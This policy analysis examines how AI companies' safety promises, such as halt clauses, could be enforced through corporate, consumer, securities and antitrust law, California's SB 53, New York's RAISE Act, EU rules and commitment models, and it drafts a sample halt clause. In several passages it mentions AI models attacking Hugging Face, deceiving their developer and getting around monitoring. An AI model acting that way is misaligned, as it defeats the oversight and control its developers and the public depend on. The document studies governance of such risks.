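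Under Delaware's law on public benefit corporations, stockholders can sue over the balance between profit and public purpose only if they together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, at least $2 million of its shares. OpenAI is still private, so at its valuation of $852 billion, suing would take about $17 billion of stock. Few holders have that much, and most of them invested to make money. Anthropic listed its shares in November, so a handful of worried investors could now sue its directors. The same will be true of OpenAI once it lists.

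Such a claim would still be hard to win. Directors meet the duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and if someone of sound judgement could approve it. A board that read a safety report before releasing a risky model would probably meet that standard.

Consumer-protection law is about deception, so it matters whether a company changes its promise openly. A company that advertised a promise to pause after secretly deciding never to do so would be taking a serious legal risk, but one that announces a new policy misleads nobody about what it will do next. The FTC has sometimes held companies to an old promise after they changed it. In 2004 it took action against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' personal data, then rewrote its privacy policy and rented out data it had already collected, which the old promise still covered. A company that drops a promise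 to pause has nothing comparable that it obtained under the old promise, unless customers could show that they had paid for a product because of it.

Securities law becomes relevant once a promise appears in a company's filings. Investors who relied on a false registration statement when buying shares can sue without proving that the company intended to mislead them. This probably encourages candour. Anthropic revised its account of how far AI was accelerating its research twice in the 15 days after it filed for its listing. But securities law compensates investors for financial losses, so if Anthropic dropped a safety promise and its share price rose, its investors would have no loss to claim. A company can also protect itself by warning investors that it may never carry out a promise.

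### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit is the most prominent attempt to enforce an AI company's founding mission. Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He accused Altman and Brockman of secretly turning it into a moneymaking business, and he also sued Microsoft.

Musk's claims that failed at trial included breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, although Deseret News (2026) described the case as being about a breach of OpenAI's founding contract. On the charitable trust claim, Musk argued in effect that he had given money for a particular charitable purpose and that OpenAI had to keep using it for that. In an unjust enrichment claim, the plaintiff asks a court to take away gains that it would be unfair for the defendants to keep. Deseret News reported that Musk wanted $150 billion,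 while The Decoder (2026) reported $134 billion.

OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's donations had carried no conditions, and that OpenAI had needed to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. They also called the lawsuit a tactic to slow a rival, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. Musk denied this, but he had founded a competing company, xAI, in 2023.

The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. On May 18, 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, so the decision belonged to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims. The jurors answered only the questions about the time limit, according to The Decoder, so the court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

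Musk called the result "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). An appeal would be difficult because when Musk learned of the alleged harm is a question of fact, and appeals courts usually defer to the trial court on those. Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot" (Fortune, 2026). Even if Musk won the appeal, he would probably still have to prove his claims.

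Musk's case is weak evidence about whether a donor can enforce a charity's mission, since a donor who sued earlier might have won. It is better evidence that such cases are hard to bring. Musk was a founder, knew first-hand what OpenAI had told its donors, and could afford years of litigation, while most people who care about OpenAI's promises have none of these advantages.

The time limit is a particular problem for promises about AGI because a company can move away from them gradually. OpenAI created a for-profit company in 2019, took a further $10 billion from Microsoft in 2023 and removed its profit cap in 2025. In 2019 it might have been hard to show in court that OpenAI had done anything wrong yet, but someone who waited for an unmistakable breach before suing could find that the time limit had started running years earlier.

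The lawsuit did help the public in one way, by forcing the companies to disclose documents. Without it, outsiders might still not know how the original contract with Microsoft defined AGI. But the documents came out years after the companies had made the decisions described in them.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, avoids many of these problems because nobody has to show a loss or a contract. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts most of its duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires each of these large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover how the company:

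- sets and tests for dangerous capability thresholds;
- applies safeguards, and reviews them before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company;
- uses outside assessors;
- protects unreleased model weights from theft;
- manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including from models that get around oversight.

SB 53 lets each company decide what its framework says, so a framework could comply with no halt clause, or with a very high threshold for halting. But if a company promises in its framework to stop training at a certain point, it breaks the law if it trains past that point.

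The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue for it. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million while amending the bill, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. OpenAI took in about $13.1 billion in 2025, so the largest fine for a single violation would cost it about 40 minutes of revenue. A company determined to release a valuable model would hardly notice the fine, though the lawsuit itself might worry it more.

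The attorney general also has to find out about the violation. An earlier draft, as described by the California State Assembly, would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them and relies partly on whistleblowers instead. Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can report violations to the attorney general and sue if the company retaliates. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about a company's compliance with its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

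The duty to report incidents covers only "critical safety incidents", most kinds of which involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. A company must also report when a model deceives it to get around the company's controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face did little damage and grew out of an internal test, so OpenAI could argue that it did not have to report the attack.

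A company can change its framework whenever it likes, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) noted that the law does not define a "material modification". The law also does not require the justification to be good. A company could remove a halt clause on March 1, start a training run the next day that the clause would have stopped, and tell the public at the end of the month.

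Companies can also keep their boldest promises out of the document they use to comply with the law. Anthropic published a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* for SB 53 in December 2025 and continued to treat its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI did something similar with its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. California could argue that the voluntary policies count too, because the law defines a framework broadly as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for handling catastrophic risks. This reading is plausible, but the attorney general would have to win the argument to collect a fine, and the fine would be fairly small.

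### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* copies much of California's law, including the duty to comply with a published framework and the 30-day rule for changes. It rules out private lawsuits for violations.

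The amendment to New York's RAISE Act cut the maximum penalties to a tenth, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explained. A first violation can now cost a company up to $1 million, and each later one up to $3 million. New York also dropped third-party audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

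In some ways New York's law is still stricter than California's. Companies must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their frameworks, and they have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. They must also register with a new state office and pay its running costs. The office opened registration on November 10, 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A regulator with its own staff and budget is more likely to notice when a company quietly stops following its framework.

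Hochul has said that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). This would be a different kind of rule, because the state would choose the safeguard and the company could not remove it by amendment. But AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares these laws with a similar one in Illinois, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

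### The European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act has had rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, with extra duties for the most capable ones. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules a year later. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company with OpenAI's 2025 revenue, 3% would be about $390 million.

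Most leading developers rely on a voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that do not sign can demonstrate compliance in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes further than either American law. Signatories must define tiers of risk, justify which risks they consider acceptable, and describe the safeguards each tier would require. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached, which would give regulators some warning. If a model's risks are not acceptable, the signatory must add safeguards and reassess the risks before proceeding. This is close to a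 halt clause, though the company decides which risks are acceptable.

When a signatory changes its framework, it must record how and why, and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. At least once a year, it must review whether it has followed the framework and list any failures and the reasons for them.

Any person or company can complain to the AI Office about a suspected violation, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026). That gives outsiders an easy way to draw attention to a broken promise, but the office decides whether to act. Gao also quotes Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the law, complaining that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

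### Whether a company could delete a halt clause

Suppose a company has promised in its published framework to stop training when a model becomes too dangerous, then reaches that point and wants to continue.

| | California | New York, from 2027 | European Union, for signatories of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the clause | A violation, up to $1 million | A violation, up to $1 million or, for later violations, $3 million | Evidence of a violation; fines up to 3% of turnover |
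| Deleting it first | Allowed, with published reasons within 30 days | Allowed, with published reasons within 30 days | Allowed, with recorded reasons, but the model's risks must still be acceptable |
| Power to block the model over this | No | No | Yes |

The American laws therefore do more to control how a company drops a promise than whether it does. This is still useful, because the company has to state its reasons in public, and critics can compare them with what it said when it made the promise. In Europe, a company that deletes its own clause must still keep the risks acceptable. If the AI Office disagreed with the company's judgement of those risks, it could demand safeguards or restrict the model. The Office's powers were only four months old at the start of December 2026, and it is uncertain how it will use them in such a dispute.

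In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy and replaced the best-known halt clause in the industry, without clearly breaking any law that might have enforced it. SB 53 had been in force for less than two months, and Anthropic probably complied with it, even if the policy counted as a framework, because it published its reasons along with the new version. New York's law had not taken effect, and the Commission could not yet impose fines. The older laws offered little more basis for enforcement, because Anthropic was not a charity, had no contract with the public, announced the change openly and had not yet listed its shares.

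### Antitrust law

Keeping some promises could get a company into legal trouble. The Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The US government can sue, and customers or rivals who lose money can sue for three times their losses. A company that pauses on its own does not violate this ban, because it has made no agreement with a competitor. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to train smaller models for a year, they would be agreeing to limit what they produce, and courts treat such agreements harshly.

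Good intentions may not help AI companies much if an agreement between them is challenged under antitrust law. An association of engineers once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), holding that competitors cannot justify such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies would have better evidence of danger than the engineers did, but would face the same objection.

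Companies can cooperate more safely in other ways. They can generally lobby together for a law that would slow them all down, and they can share safety research or agree on how to test models. An agreement raises more problems the closer it comes to limiting who may build what, and when. The White House Accord calls for similar controls at each company without limiting anyone's output, so it raises fewer problems than a joint slowdown would.

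If OpenAI merged with a rival to keep its promise to assist it, the Clayton Act would apply. The act bans mergers that may substantially lessen competition, though regulators could decide not to challenge this one.

Amodei wants government support for coordination between companies, which in practice would mean an exemption from antitrust rules or official approval under them. One precedent is the Defense Production Act, which lets the federal government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims for actions they take under those agreements. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic.

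An antitrust exemption for AI could cover shared safety tests and limits on training while leaving agreements on prices and wages illegal. The best objection is that the exemption might protect the leading companies from new competitors. Government supervision and an expiry date would reduce this risk. A law that imposed the same limit on every company would remove the need for an exemption, because the companies would not have to agree among themselves.

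### The bills in Congress

Three major proposals for regulating frontier AI were before Congress as of December 4, 2026, and none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could test models and block dangerous ones, and all would leave stronger state laws in place.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
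- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act would affect the promises most. Its limits would apply to careful and careless companies alike, which would answer Anthropic's main argument against pausing alone. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so a company like Hugging Face could bring a claim without showing that a promise had been broken. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and in September Amodei was already worried about what a swarm of AI agents might do within 6 to 12 months.

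### How companies kept earlier promises

Until stronger laws exist, a company's record is some of the best evidence of whether it will keep its promises. The most systematic study covers voluntary commitments that the White House secured in 2023. Seven companies signed in July, eight more in September, and Apple the following year. Their promises included testing their models before release, protecting them from theft and earning the public's trust.

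*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A score of zero means that a company had published nothing to earn a point. The company may still have protected its weights, since there are good reasons to keep some security measures secret. But a promise is hard to rely on if outsiders cannot tell whether the company has kept it. The scores may also be too high for companies that write a lot about safety without doing much.

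The wording of the commitments also limited what companies had promised. In July, the commitments covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, so a company that stayed slightly behind its rivals might have had to do very little. In September, the White House changed the standard for new signatories to each company's own most advanced model. The companies intended the commitments to last only until regulations covered the same issues.

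Newer scorecards mostly measure safety practices in general rather than whether companies kept particular promises. The highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 AI Safety Index was a C+, which went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Such low grades are a useful warning about the industry, but a company can get one without breaking a promise, for example if its promises were weak.

OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety research is a clearer test, because it included a number. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It pledged to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years. Within a year, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left and OpenAI had disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported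 in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power.

The pledge was less precise than the figure of a fifth suggested. It covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, a fixed amount that would shrink as a share of the total as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, the whole pledge would be less than 1% of the total by 2026. OpenAI set no schedule, so in 2024 it could still have argued that it had three years left. Nobody outside the company could see how much computing power the team used, and the team had no way to demand more.

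OpenAI did eventually devote a lot of computing power to one kind of safety work, monitoring its own models. But it expanded that monitoring only after its models attacked Hugging Face, three years after the pledge.

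## How to make the promises harder to renegotiate

OpenAI specified how much computing power it would give its safety team, but the team had no way to enforce the pledge. If a company wants people to rely on its promises, it has to give someone else the power to enforce them, and choose someone who won't want to waive them.

### A promise to halt, in numbers

Suppose an AI company is considering a promise to stop training if its models become dangerous before its safeguards are ready. The promise is worth $2 billion to the company today, because it makes recruitment easier and regulators friendlier. The company sees a 5% chance that it will ever have to stop, which would cost it $20 billion. The expected cost is therefore $1 billion, so the company can expect to gain $1 billion by making the promise, even if it intends to keep it.

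When the trigger arrives, the company has already received the $2 billion of benefits, so it compares the $20 billion cost of stopping with the penalty it expects for continuing. It will stop only if the penalty, multiplied by the chance that somebody enforces it, is more than $20 billion.

| Chance of enforcement | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | $20 billion |
| 50% | $40 billion |
| 10% | $200 billion |
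| 1% | $2 trillion |

Even if enforcement were certain, a fine would have to be about $20 billion to deter the company. Current maximums are far lower. California's is $1 million for a violation, and the European Union's, for a company with OpenAI's 2025 revenue, is about 2% of the $20 billion.

The threat of reputational damage reduces the penalty needed to deter a company from breaking its promise. If breaking it would gain the company $20 billion but lose it $8 billion through departing staff and customers, the expected penalty only has to exceed $12 billion. But a company that openly rewrites its promise before the trigger occurs will probably damage its reputation less than one that breaks it.

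The company should want the penalty to be large. If recruits and regulators can see that it will carry on regardless, they will give it no credit for the promise, and it will lose its $1 billion gain. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that governments have the same problem. A government that doesn't want anyone to build on a flood plain may say it will never pay for flood defences there. But people know that once the houses exist, the government will prefer to protect them, so they build. The paper recommended rules even for policymakers who are not "stupid or evil", because choosing the best action at each moment can lead to a worse result overall.

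### Adding a rival

Now suppose two companies, A and B, reach the trigger at the same time. The table shows each company's profit over the next year, in billions of dollars. If both continue, they earn less than if both halt, because they compete harder and are more likely to cause a disaster that ruins them.

| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | A earns 60, B earns 60 | A earns 10, B earns 80 |
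| A continues | A earns 80, B earns 10 | A earns 30, B earns 30 |

If A has promised to halt regardless of what B does, B earns 80 by continuing and 60 by halting, so it continues. A then earns 10 by halting but could earn 30 by breaking its promise. A large enough penalty for breaking the promise could still make A halt, but it wouldn't stop B.

A conditional promise works better here. A promises to halt for as long as B does, and to resume if it finds that B has not. If A would take three months to find out, B would earn $42.5 billion by cheating, at the higher rate for a quarter of the year and the lower rate for the rest. That is less than the $60 billion it would earn by halting. If A would take nine months, B would earn $67.5 billion by cheating. The promise holds without a court to enforce it as long as each company can detect and respond to a breach within about seven months.

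But as with Anthropic's conditions about its rivals, if each company expects the other to continue, both can keep such promises without halting.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found the same pattern in a more realistic model. Two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once either company's AI gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the danger is low, the companies race. If it is high enough, neither company benefits from racing, whatever the other does. At levels of danger in between, they may both race or both hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

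In one example from this middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns slightly less than if it races from the start (0.3396 versus 0.3448 for every unit of its initial profit rate). By the same formulas, two evenly matched companies that both slow down earn much more, at 0.40 each.

Fudenberg and Koh also considered the case where companies can hide progress until they release a model. In part of the middle range, restraint lasts only if the delay before release is short enough, because a longer delay lets a company that cheats build a bigger lead before its rival can respond. AI companies now have models well ahead of the ones they sell, so a conditional promise that relies on watching rivals' releases would probably fail.

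### Who can release the company from its promise

*Renegotiation* means that those with the power to change a promise agree to change or cancel it. *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1990) points out that courts usually let the parties to a contract do this. The paper gives the example of a teacher who announces a test for Tuesday so that her pupils will study on Monday. By Tuesday the pupils have studied, and everyone would be happier without the test. But if the pupils expect her to cancel it, they won't study.

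The original result comes from *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (Dewatripont, 1988). A company that wants to deter competitors promises its workers high severance pay. This makes layoffs expensive, so competitors should expect the company to keep up production if they enter its market. But once a competitor has entered, the company and its workers both gain by cancelling the severance pay and cutting production. The contract therefore doesn't deter competitors if the company and its workers have the same information.

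A promise lasts only as long as the people who can release the company from it want it kept. A company that makes a promise on its website can release itself. OpenAI and Microsoft could release each other from their AGI clause, and did so once both preferred a fixed date.

Bringing in an outsider may not solve this, because the company can renegotiate with the outsider too. Suppose the company promises to stop and agrees to pay a charity $30 billion if it continues. Continuing is worth $20 billion to the company, so it would rather stop than pay. But it could offer the charity $5 billion to waive the penalty. The charity would gain $5 billion, since it would otherwise get nothing, and the company would gain $15 billion. Dewatripont and Maskin concluded that such a scheme needs an outsider whom nobody can bribe, and that a reputation for being incorruptible could therefore be valuable.

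Private information can make renegotiation harder, and *Commitment without reputation* (Gerratana and Kockesen, 2015) studies which commitments can survive because of it. A trustee who cannot tell whether a company's new model is safe has a good reason to refuse a waiver. Institutions can also make a promise harder to undo. In another of Dewatripont and Maskin's examples, a bank wants borrowers to know that it will not rescue bad projects. This promise is not credible if the bank has money to spare, but it is if the bank has none left and any new lender would know less about the project. Similarly, a company that leaves the keys to its largest computing cluster with an outsider would find it harder to change its mind quickly.

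### Five ways to weaken a promise

A company that wants to loosen a promise has several options:

- It can delete the promise, as OpenAI did with its cap on investors' profits.
- It can redefine the trigger. Google DeepMind's threshold for automated research once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of progress as an example, but a later version referred only to "historical rates".
- It can change who judges the trigger, or give itself more discretion over outside scrutiny. OpenAI once promised to continue to give outside researchers and governments access to its models, then made third-party evaluation discretionary.
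- It can add an exception for rivals' conduct, as OpenAI did in April 2025.
- It can turn the promise into a goal or a recommendation to the whole industry, as Anthropic did with much of its safety policy in February 2026.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), the source of the Google DeepMind and OpenAI access examples, compared successive versions of AI companies' safety frameworks. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to a less binding place. In their own explanations, companies did not clearly identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

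Language models did much of the coding, and no other person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The study also counts a small change the same as removing a halt clause. But the difference between weakenings and strengthenings appeared in seven of the eight revisions that companies explained. When Google DeepMind dropped its numerical example, its announcement described the thresholds as "sharpened".

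Changing the trigger is probably the hardest of these to notice, because the company can raise the danger level that triggers a halt without changing the sentence that promises one.

### Giving outsiders power over the promise

The most direct remedy is to let someone outside the company enforce the promise. When Anthropic loosened its policy in May 2025, "no external body could object, demand justification, or impose consequences", according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). Anthropic could have signed a contract that gave an independent trustee the right to sue. Corporate bonds often work this way. Since 1939, American law has required an independent trustee for most bonds that companies sell to the public, so that small investors do not each have to go to court.

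Legislators could instead give the public the right to sue. The Clean Air Act of 1970 lets citizens sue polluters, with some conditions. Public enforcement makes it harder for a company to buy off its critics, but it also exposes the company to lawsuits from rivals and from people who misunderstand the technology. A trustee seems better suited to AI because it could see confidential evidence that no company would show to the public. The main risk is that the trustee does too little. Bond trustees have few duties until a borrower defaults, and a trustee who waited that long to examine a dangerous model would be too late.

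A second remedy is to let outsiders decide whether the trigger has occurred. Credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, are a close precedent. Since 2009, committees of banks and investors have decided what counts as a default. On March 1, 2012, one of them ruled that Greece's debt restructuring did not yet qualify. Eight days later, after Greece had forced reluctant lenders to take part, the committee ruled that it qualified, and the swaps paid out. An obvious weakness is that committee members often have money at stake in their rulings.

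An outside judge of AI would need to see some of the company's most valuable secrets, and every person who sees them might leak them. The company could also choose friendly judges or withhold evidence from them. The panel that OpenAI and Microsoft planned for AGI could not have acted until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, so a judge for a halt clause should be able to open an inquiry without the company's permission.

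### Making changes slow or one-way

A company could promise that changes to its policy will take effect only after a notice period. Kydland and Prescott suggested delaying new rules on taxes, spending and money by two years so that a government could not adjust them to suit the moment. Similarly, under the US Constitution, members of Congress can vote to raise their own pay, but the raise starts only after the next House election.

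The notice period has to be longer than the time over which a company can foresee the trigger. If Anthropic had needed to give 12 months' notice in February 2026, its old policy would still have applied in November, when it announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. The old policy measured progress differently and might not have required a halt, but Anthropic would have had to decide under rules it wrote before it knew the answer.

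A delay before a company can change its promises also makes it live with its mistakes for longer. If the delay fails, it will likely be because the company ignores it when the stakes are high. The United States had to give six months' notice before leaving a treaty with Russia on medium-range missiles, but when it gave notice in February 2019, it immediately suspended its obligations, arguing that Russia was already violating the treaty.

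Notice is also useful only if readers can tell what is changing. Zhu proposes that companies list every material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Such a list would take very little work. Anthropic has published marked-up versions of most of its recent revisions, but not of version 3.0, the largest. Zhu counted 86 material changes in that revision and found that Anthropic's explanation did not mention 27 of them.

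A stricter rule would let a company strengthen its promises but not weaken them. Under the Paris climate agreement, each country's new pledge should go further than its previous one. But the targets are not legally binding, and a country can leave the agreement, as the United States has done twice. Similarly, a company that could not relax part of its policy could abandon all of it.

One-way rules also make honest mistakes permanent. If a company sets a threshold so low that a harmless model crosses it, the company can never raise the threshold. It is also not always clear whether a change makes a promise stricter. For example, a company might adopt a test that catches more of the dangerous models but give itself longer to respond.

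### Putting money or shares at risk

A company could deposit money or shares with an escrow agent, who would give them away if the company broke its promise. This makes the penalty much more certain, because nobody has to win a lawsuit and then collect the money. American coal companies have had to post bonds of this kind since 1977. If a company leaves without restoring the land, the regulator uses the bond to pay for the work. But some states accepted large companies' own guarantees instead of money from outside, and several of those companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016.

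An escrow deposit ties up money that the company could have spent on research, and it has to be very large. If a company worth $800 billion would gain $20 billion by continuing work it had promised to stop, a deposit of 2.5% of its shares would roughly match the gain. But if continuing would raise its value to $1.2 trillion, the owners would have to lose a third of the company to be no better off. Few boards would agree to that, so escrow works best when the company would gain only moderately from breaking its promise.

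Shares have an advantage over cash because they gain value if breaking the promise makes the company more valuable. A single charity might sell the company a waiver, but many recipients would be harder to buy off quietly because each would have to agree.

### Binding rivals as well

Companies or countries could make the same promise to each other and check that everyone keeps it. Nobody wants to go first, but an agreement can wait to take effect until enough parties have joined. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, took effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's use of those chemicals, had ratified it. AI companies could sign a halt clause that takes effect once the signatories hold a similar share of the industry's computing power. Requiring every company to join, as in the model by Bova and colleagues,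 would let any one company block the agreement.

A mutual pause can weaken with time even if nobody cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. Both keep adding computing power during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumes can advance. The country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up if it resumed at the start, but less than six months if it resumed after two years, which would leave the leader much less time to notice and respond.

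Gan calculated how long each country would still prefer to cooperate under different conditions:

| Conditions | Cooperation lasts until |
|---|---|
| Basic example | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries also do matching safety research that the other can verify | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |

These figures depend on assumed costs and payoffs, and the model concerns governments, not companies. But the mechanism is plausible, so a mutual promise should probably include limits on new computing power or inspections that become more frequent over time. Companies would also need protection from antitrust law.

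A law can bind companies that would never sign a voluntary commitment. Nuclear power has been regulated this way for decades. In March 1979 the US nuclear regulator ordered five reactors to shut down after learning of an error in the calculations of how well their pipes would withstand an earthquake. The owners had to comply, and none of them lost ground to a competitor that had kept quiet about the same error.

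Some companies say they want binding rules. In June, Anthropic called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI" (Quartz, 2026). But no American law yet requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* by ARI, an advocacy group that favours regulation.

Laws take years to pass and are hard to correct. A government may also relax a law rather than shut down a company if hospitals, banks and the army have all come to depend on the company's models. Investors who expect this will fund the company as though the law did not exist.

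### A sample halt clause

This invented clause combines several of the remedies. The company has signed it as a contract with an independent charity, the Halt Trust.

> We will stop training models more capable than our current best if the panel finds that one of our models, other than in a test designed to provoke this, has broken into an outside system or deceived us to get around our monitoring. We will also stop if the panel cannot rule out that AI has doubled our pace of progress, unless we show the panel that our safeguards are adequate. The trust will appoint five experts to the panel. No trustee or panel member may own our shares, or work for us while serving or for three years afterwards. The panel may see whatever our safety staff can see and may open an inquiry at any time. We will pause the training in question for up to 30 days while it decides, or for longer if we withhold evidence.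 A stop ends when the panel finds our safeguards adequate. The panel may also let us resume, within limits that it sets, if it finds that a less careful developer will soon build an equally dangerous model and that our stopping makes a catastrophe more likely. It will publish its reasons. We have placed 5% of our shares in escrow. If we break this clause, the escrow agent will divide them among the 200 charities listed below. Only the trust and all 200 charities together can waive this. Stricter changes to this clause take effect at once. Any other change needs the trust's consent and 12 months' notice, and will not affect a stop or inquiry that has already begun. The panel decides which changes are stricter. The trust may sue us to enforce this clause. If a government lawfully orders us to continue, and we did not seek the order, we will do only what it requires. We will publish and challenge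 the order if the law allows, and will not forfeit our shares by obeying it.

The wording on deception follows *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), which lists a similar event as a safety incident. If the company is worth $800 billion, the shares in escrow are worth $40 billion. With $20 billion to gain by continuing, the company would stop if it saw more than a 50% chance of losing the shares.

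### Three tests of the clause

The first test of a promise is whether it holds when a rival is about to overtake the company, which is when it is under most pressure. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who fell behind in a simplified race made more unsafe choices, although this came from an exploratory analysis of a short game. A penalty of $40 billion in forfeited shares would not make a company stop if losing the lead would cost it $60 billion.

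The company might therefore break the clause unless the panel lets it resume. The panel should refuse if the rival is careful, since the company would then lose only money and prestige. If the rival is careless, the panel has a harder decision, which it would have to make without being able to inspect the rival. The clause at least takes that decision away from the company that would profit from resuming. It also makes stopping the default when the evidence is poor, whereas Anthropic's current policy makes continuing the default.

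The second test is a disputed measurement. For example, METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace fell just short of a doubling but was too uncertain to rule one out. In that case, the sample clause would require Anthropic to stop unless it had already shown that its safeguards were adequate.

The clause would therefore cause some false alarms. A company actually moving at 1.6 times its earlier pace might have to stop because its data were poor. But that risk would give the company a reason to collect and share better data, whereas a company that judges its own threshold may benefit from uncertainty. The 30-day limit keeps an inquiry from becoming an indefinite halt. It also gives the company a reason to slow the panel with excess paperwork, so the panel would need enough staff to work quickly.

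The clause does worst on the third test, a government order to continue, because no private contract can override a valid law. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put government orders first, and it protects them from paying damages to others for obeying. In April 2020 President Trump used it to try to keep meat-processing plants open during the pandemic. It is uncertain whether a court would let a president use it to make a company train a new AI model.

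The clause can stop the company from doing more than the government demands, and it gives the company no excuse if the company asked for the order. But the company couldn't meet the requirement to publish if the order were secret, and officials who wanted to help the company could issue an order without a formal request. Only legislation could limit the government's power to do this, and a later government could repeal it.

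### The case against rigid promises

People who write a halt clause years in advance may get it badly wrong. Suppose criminals have found a way to misuse a company's current model, and the best remedy is a more capable successor that is better at refusing them. A ban on training more capable models would keep the dangerous one in use longer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, AI that is already ahead of safety research remains a risk during a pause.

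Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, defended its rewrite on similar grounds. Mowshowitz reports that Karnofsky considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Karnofsky argued that anyone should expect a completely new way of managing risk to change dramatically. One critic replied that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time.

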